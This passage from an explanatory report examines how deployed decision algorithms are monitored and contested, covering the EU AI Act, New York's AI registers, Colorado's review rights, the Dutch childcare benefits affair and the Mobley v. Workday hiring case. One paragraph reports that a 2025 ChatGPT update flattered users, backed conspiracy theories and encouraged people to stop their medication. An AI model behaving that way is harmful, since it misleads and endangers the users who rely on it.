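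| Public registers | Everyone | Nobody | The government |
| Ethics boards and repeated ethics audits | Whoever the organisation allows | Usually only the organisation | The organisation |

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes the broadest duties. Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data, including data from deployers, on how their systems perform throughout their working lives. Article 73 also requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadlines range from two to 15 days depending on the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). A deployer that believes a system poses a risk must suspend it and tell the developer and the regulator.

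The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template to help detect risks early and act on them quickly. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the monitoring and reporting duties as in force since 2 August 2026. But the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027, so there is little evidence yet about how well the reporting works.

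Incident reporting suits harms that someone can recognise when they happen, such as a death. The Act's definition of an incident also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover discrimination. But a person investigated by the city can't detect a two-point gap in error rates from their own case, so the developer has to find the gap in its monitoring data before it can report it.

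After a medical model is updated, the results of its earlier tests may no longer hold. Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. In its December 2024 guidance, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess the risks. A manufacturer might, for example, get permission to retrain a model every six months as long as the model still detects 90% of cases. The plan should also include tests for each patient group, since updates to the surgical models in veterans' hospitals sometimes widened the gaps between groups.

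In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed the name "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring medical algorithms in use, by analogy with the monitoring of drugs after approval. Hospitals are well placed to do this because they have records of what later happens to their patients. But a small hospital may lack statisticians and have too few patients in each group for the analysis, and it has to pay for the work itself.

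### Reports from the people affected

Complaints can reveal a problem much faster than error rates can. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting anyone affected by an AI system report a bad experience. An organisation then combines the reports over time, looks for patterns and acts on them. One model is the US vaccine reporting system, where officials compare the number of reports of a side effect with the number they would normally expect, and an unusual number leads to an investigation.

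Suppose the group that supplies 30 cases a month, about 7% of the city's applicants, makes 12 of the first 60 complaints. If every applicant were equally likely to complain, the city would expect about four complaints from this group, and the chance of 12 or more would be roughly one in a thousand. That is a good reason to investigate after only 60 complaints, but it doesn't prove unfairness, since a local charity may have helped members of the group to complain. Underreporting is more worrying, because people who distrust the city may not complain at all, and the city would then wrongly take the low number of complaints as a good sign.

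Informal reporting has already worked at least once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, supported conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. The company withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues note that this problem affected many users and produced examples that people wanted to share. A flaw that affected only a few people, or produced dull examples, might have gone unnoticed. Dai and colleagues know of no public system in mainstream use that meets their full definition, so the evidence for one still comes mostly from vaccines, aviation and small studies.

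Existing incident databases consist mostly of news stories about many different AI systems. A developer can search them for kinds of harm it hadn't considered, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them, because they don't record how many people used each system without trouble.

Ethics boards can look at a system's purpose as well as its errors, but they often lack the power to stop a project. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a plan to put armed drones in schools, shortly after most of its ethics board had advised against a smaller trial with police. The company paused the project only when nine board members publicly resigned.

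Repeated ethics audits, which check an organisation's procedures against its stated principles, have a related weakness. Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi followed one at the drug company AstraZeneca for a year and reported in 2022 that the main difficulties were ordinary ones, such as agreeing on what the audit covered, applying the same standards across a decentralised company, and measuring whether anything had changed.

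### New York's incomplete registers

People outside a government can't monitor a system they don't know exists. New York City publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use in decisions that materially affect the public. The latest list, which covers 2025, has 86 tools from 19 agencies, up from 55 tools the year before. Another 39 agencies took part and reported none. The increase could mean that agencies are using more tools or that they are reporting more of the tools they already had.

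The New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's AI oversight on 27 August 2026, following up one from 2023. It found that by April the city had only partly carried out each of the three earlier recommendations. The city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for public concerns, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies decide for themselves what to report, and some risk assessments are voluntary. Smart Cities Dive also reports that the city had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

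In reply, a city spokesperson pointed to the record number of tools in the latest list. The Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which the city council voted to create in November 2025, was due by June. In July, City Hall said that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six posts. Even if all six people only assessed tools, each would have more than 14 to cover, counting only the tools that agencies have reported.

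New York State has had similar trouble with its own list of AI tools. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, found that only 13 of about 100 state agencies had reported any AI that directly affects the public, for a total of 19 programs. The motor vehicles department had listed two tools but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. The state police were not on the list. Agencies can ask to keep a tool off the public list for safety or privacy reasons, so some of the gaps may be deliberate. But the state's technology office did not independently check the entries, and readers cannot tell whether a missing tool was withheld or overlooked.

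An auditor could estimate what share of AI tools is missing from the register by choosing some agencies at random, searching their contracts and payments for AI tools, and counting how many of those tools the register includes. If the search finds 40 tools and 24 of them are in the register, the register is probably missing about 40% of the tools that such a search can find. This share would be a better measure of progress than the total number of entries.

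### Whether the public bears the harm first

Critics object that monitoring finds a harm only after someone has suffered it. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) make this point about chatbots, whose effects researchers have mostly studied "retrospectively, after harms or benefits have already emerged". They propose testing models in advance on simulated users, and ran 48,540 conversations with ten leading models. In tests for a harmful behaviour, the models avoided it only 53.1% of the time.

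These tests measure how a model behaves towards a simulated person, which a developer should want to know before release, but they don't measure what happens to a real person. A second model judged the simulated conversations, and its verdict matched the majority verdict of human experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed. Advance testing can prevent many of the harms that researchers have thought of, but someone still has to look for harms they haven't thought of.

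Supporters of staged release can also reply that it limits how many people a bad system reaches. In a trial on 1,000 applications, with the model's flags used for half of them, the invented city would wrongly flag about 45 people, compared with 450 in a full year. But caseworkers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly choose 110 in every 1,000 applicants, as in the earlier comparison, they would have wrongly investigated about 55 of the 500 people in the model's half of the trial without the model.

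This reply is weaker if the deployer doesn't wait for the trial's results before expanding use. The Dane County Criminal Justice Council (2019) announced that the score would be available for all defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, as soon as the randomised part of the trial ended. The final results came four years later and showed no clear harm, but nobody could have known that when the wider use began.

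How a deployer treats the people in its trial also matters. Dane County notified defendants in custody that they were part of the study, which is better than saying nothing but less than the consent that medical trials normally require. A benefit applicant can hardly refuse to take part if refusing means going without the money. The city can at least tell applicants which process handled their case. It should also set an end date in advance and return to the old process then unless the results justify continuing.

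## Appeals, human review and liability

Trials and monitoring reduce the number of people a system harms, but some people will still get a wrong decision. They need a way to get it changed, and someone who must compensate them for the damage.

### What a person needs to contest a decision

Suppose the invented city flags a woman's benefit application and holds back her money because its records show three changes of address in a year. Two of them are a clerk's typing errors. To fix this, she has to learn that a model flagged her and that the address changes were the reason. She also needs a way to correct the record and a reviewer who has the power to release the money as well as explain the flag.

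Even a good appeals process can leave most mistakes uncorrected. The model wrongly flags 90 of every 1,000 applicants. If half of those 90 understand the notice they receive, a third of that half appeal, and the reviewer corrects 60% of the mistakes in those appeals, only nine will be fixed. The people who appeal are also likely to have more time, confidence and command of the language than those who don't. And nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour, so the city can't use appeals to find the 30 cases that the model missed.

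### The European right to contest

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

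The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap. A bank could buy a credit score, have an employee glance at it and refuse the loan, then say a person had decided, while the credit agency could say it had only supplied a number. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The duties therefore fall on the credit agency, which knows how the score works.

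In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complicated formula was not enough. The explanation could say how different data would have changed the result. For example, the city could tell the applicant that her score would have been below the threshold if she had changed address once instead of three times. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

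An explanation like this is useful when the data are wrong, but much less so when the label is wrong. A patient at the hospital that predicted costs could have learned that higher past spending would have raised her score, but not that the model should have been predicting something else.

### Colorado's new rights and the objections to them

The replacement act that Colorado passed in 2026 grants similar rights from January 2027. It covers decisions about jobs, homes, credit, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. Deployers must give general notice that they use a model. They must also describe its role in plain language within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and explain how to correct factual errors and ask for human review.

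Under the act, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and have enough information to understand the model's main factors and limitations. They must also consider the primary evidence and must not default to the model's output. But a deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and nobody has a right to correct a score or prediction. The act also excludes fraud prevention controls that other laws require, so a benefits agency might argue that the act doesn't cover its fraud model.

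People cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a deployer gets 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Under one of the draft rules the attorney general published in October, a model's output is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. The objection has some force, because if a model and a caseworker each make the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of cases even if the caseworker never looks at the output. However, a deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that its staff reviewed the case independently, and only the deployer has that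 evidence.

The Chamber also opposes giving people their final scores, because fraudsters might use them to work out a model's logic. It wants deployers to name only the categories of their data sources and to have at least a year to comply. The extra time seems reasonable, since the attorney general's final rules aren't due until the day the duties begin. But Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override, which leaves out the duties to examine the evidence and not to defer to the model.

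### Whether reviewers catch errors

Not deferring is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, and that the policies can therefore make a faulty system look acceptable while shifting blame to front-line staff. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

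Experiments since then mostly support him. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and co-authors had 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. Without the system, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants chose candidates of that race in up to 90% of cases. In a similar experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions and were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

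People do not always defer to an algorithm. Judges in the Utah bail trial released more defendants without cash bail when they saw the score, but still far fewer than the tool recommended. The experiments also tested people making an initial decision, whereas a reviewer on appeal has a complaint to read and perhaps a corrected document, which should make an error easier to spot. Little of this evidence concerns appeals, so a deployer needs to measure how well its own reviewers catch errors.

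The city could test its reviewers by mixing old files with known answers into their work. Suppose each reviewer gets 100 wrong decisions and 100 right ones. One overturns 60 of the wrong decisions and 10 of the right ones. Another overturns 60 of each. They catch the same number of errors, but the second does no better than someone deciding at random. The city should also have reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the score, so it can count how often the score changes their minds.

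### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands pays parents an allowance towards childcare in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. In 2013 the tax authority began using a learned algorithm to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent those with the highest scores to an official for checking. One of the algorithm's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International investigated the algorithm in 2021 and reported that the official received no explanation of why a score was high.

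After that, officials and the rules they followed caused most of the harm. The authority treated entitlement as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which usually barred them from a payment plan. Families went deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

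The model did not select all of these families. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies it suspected and stopped payments to hundreds of their clients at once. The algorithm's failure therefore does not explain the whole affair, but a high score could bring a blameless family to the attention of an authority that punished small mistakes very severely.

Parents could appeal throughout, but for years appeals helped very few of them. The authority often failed to say which document was missing, and it withheld relevant papers from the courts. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Its judges had the power to change the decisions, but they applied the same harsh interpretation of the law as the officials.

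In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 families. That year an internal legal adviser told the authority that it had acted wrongly and should pay compensation, but managers did not follow the advice. Parents, a lawyer, a few members of parliament, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws persisted until the affair became a national scandal. A parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The data protection authority, which had found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

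The government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 of them. A flat payment is quick because nobody has to work out what each family lost, but it is too small for a family that lost its home. Parents with larger losses could ask for an individual assessment, but many waited years for one.

### Disparate impact after the June 2026 opinion

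Dutch parents could be compensated without proving that an official had meant to discriminate. Some American job applicants have not had to prove intent either since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants. The court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, whatever the company had intended.

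Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, with the same three steps as in a lending case: a disparity, the employer's justification for it, and a less discriminatory alternative.

President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases a low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026 with *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which argues that the established approach is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions based on race. The memo would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination.

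| | The statute's three steps | The June 2026 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity | The applicant must also support this with specific facts from the first filing, and show that outside factors were not the cause |
| Justification | The employer proves job-relatedness and business necessity | The practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful, and selection procedures are presumed to be job-related |
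| Alternative | The applicant needs one only if the employer has justified the practice | The applicant needs one in every case, and it must be equally effective, including in cost |

The memo's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination. Burrows replies that the law protects every racial group and forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer with a job-related test has no reason to abandon it. That is a good answer in principle, but an employer may not know whether its test is lawful until a court rules.

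The memo also treats a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose was to alter the racial balance. That could cover an employer that chooses the less discriminatory of two equally accurate learned models. Yet the memo says that refusing an equally effective alternative can support an inference of discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memo could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for bias.

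The memo binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling (National Law Review, *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact*, 2026). It does not change Title VII, and applicants can still sue (Zheliabovskii, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, 2026). But they will have to sue without the government's help, which matters most to people who cannot afford a lawyer and a statistician.

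Some states, including New York with its new disparate impact law, have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. California's employment rules have explicitly covered automated systems since October 2025. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). An applicant's protection therefore increasingly depends on where they live or where the vendor is.

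### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched test of these laws is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed it in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

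Mobley's own record is not enough to show that a tool caused his rejections. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent applications would have about one chance in 2,700 of getting no offer. But if the person's chance each time was only 2%, perhaps because the jobs were very competitive, the chance of getting no offer would be about 13%. The plaintiffs therefore need data on many applicants, including successful ones.

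Mobley also had to show that he could sue a vendor instead of the employers. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. It accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it, according to the law firm Akin Gump. In June 2026 the court also allowed claims under California law, which can make a vendor directly liable for its own part in hiring, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. These rulings concern whether the allegations would be enough if true, and no court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

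Evidence has been harder for plaintiffs to get. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. The judge also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, although some customers were telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to run their tests under lawyers' direction to get the same protection.

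In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the group bringing the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027.

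Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained do not include it. This is a real weakness in the case, but it reflects limited access to records more than how the tools behave. Workday also points out that members of the group describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Similar rejection rates across all applicants would be strong evidence for Workday. But people generally joined the group because they had been rejected, so we would expect similar accounts from both sets of employers even if the tools did discriminate.

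### Liability or duties in advance

If the judge makes the group's members sue separately, many probably never will. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and a tool selects 500 of the men and 450 of the women. As a group, the women can show that they lost about 50 jobs, because the tool would have selected 500 of them at the men's rate. But nobody can tell which 50 of the 550 rejected women would have been selected. Each has only a 9% chance of being one of them, so none can show on her own that she probably lost a job.

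The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm only to the extent that victims are likely to sue and win. It is therefore a weaker deterrent when a harm is spread across many people who each lose little. Suppose a flawed model costs 10,000 people $300 each, and repairing it would cost $200,000. If an individual lawsuit costs $5,000, nobody will sue alone, and the company saves money by leaving the flaw in place. If a class action has a one-in-ten chance of recovering the full $3 million, the company's expected cost is $300,000, which is more than the cost of the repair.

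A great advantage of liability is that nobody has to foresee the harm. A court looks at what happened to particular people, whereas a regulator writing duties in advance has to know which systems are dangerous and which tests would reveal the danger. New York City's audit law shows how easily such a rule can require the wrong measurements. The two approaches also differ in who bears the burden of mistakes. Under liability, victims bear the loss until someone compensates them, and Mobley has waited almost four years without a ruling on his main claim. Advance duties make deployers pay to assess harmless systems, and some people wait longer for a tool that would have helped them.

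Shavell's analysis supports imposing duties before harm occurs when victims are unlikely to sue, or when the company could not pay for all the harm. People harmed by hiring and benefit models are unlikely to sue. People injured in car accidents are much more likely to, because they know about the accident and have a loss worth suing over. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive will make software producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not a wrongly refused job or benefit.

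The two approaches also depend on each other. A duty to keep each applicant's score, the model version and the final decision would cost little and would not require predicting which harms will occur. Those records would also have shown the 15,000 people in the Workday case whether the software had scored them. A duty to file bias tests with a regulator might also make the tests harder to keep confidential, since one reason the judge gave for keeping Workday's tests confidential was that the company had not submitted the data to a regulatory body.
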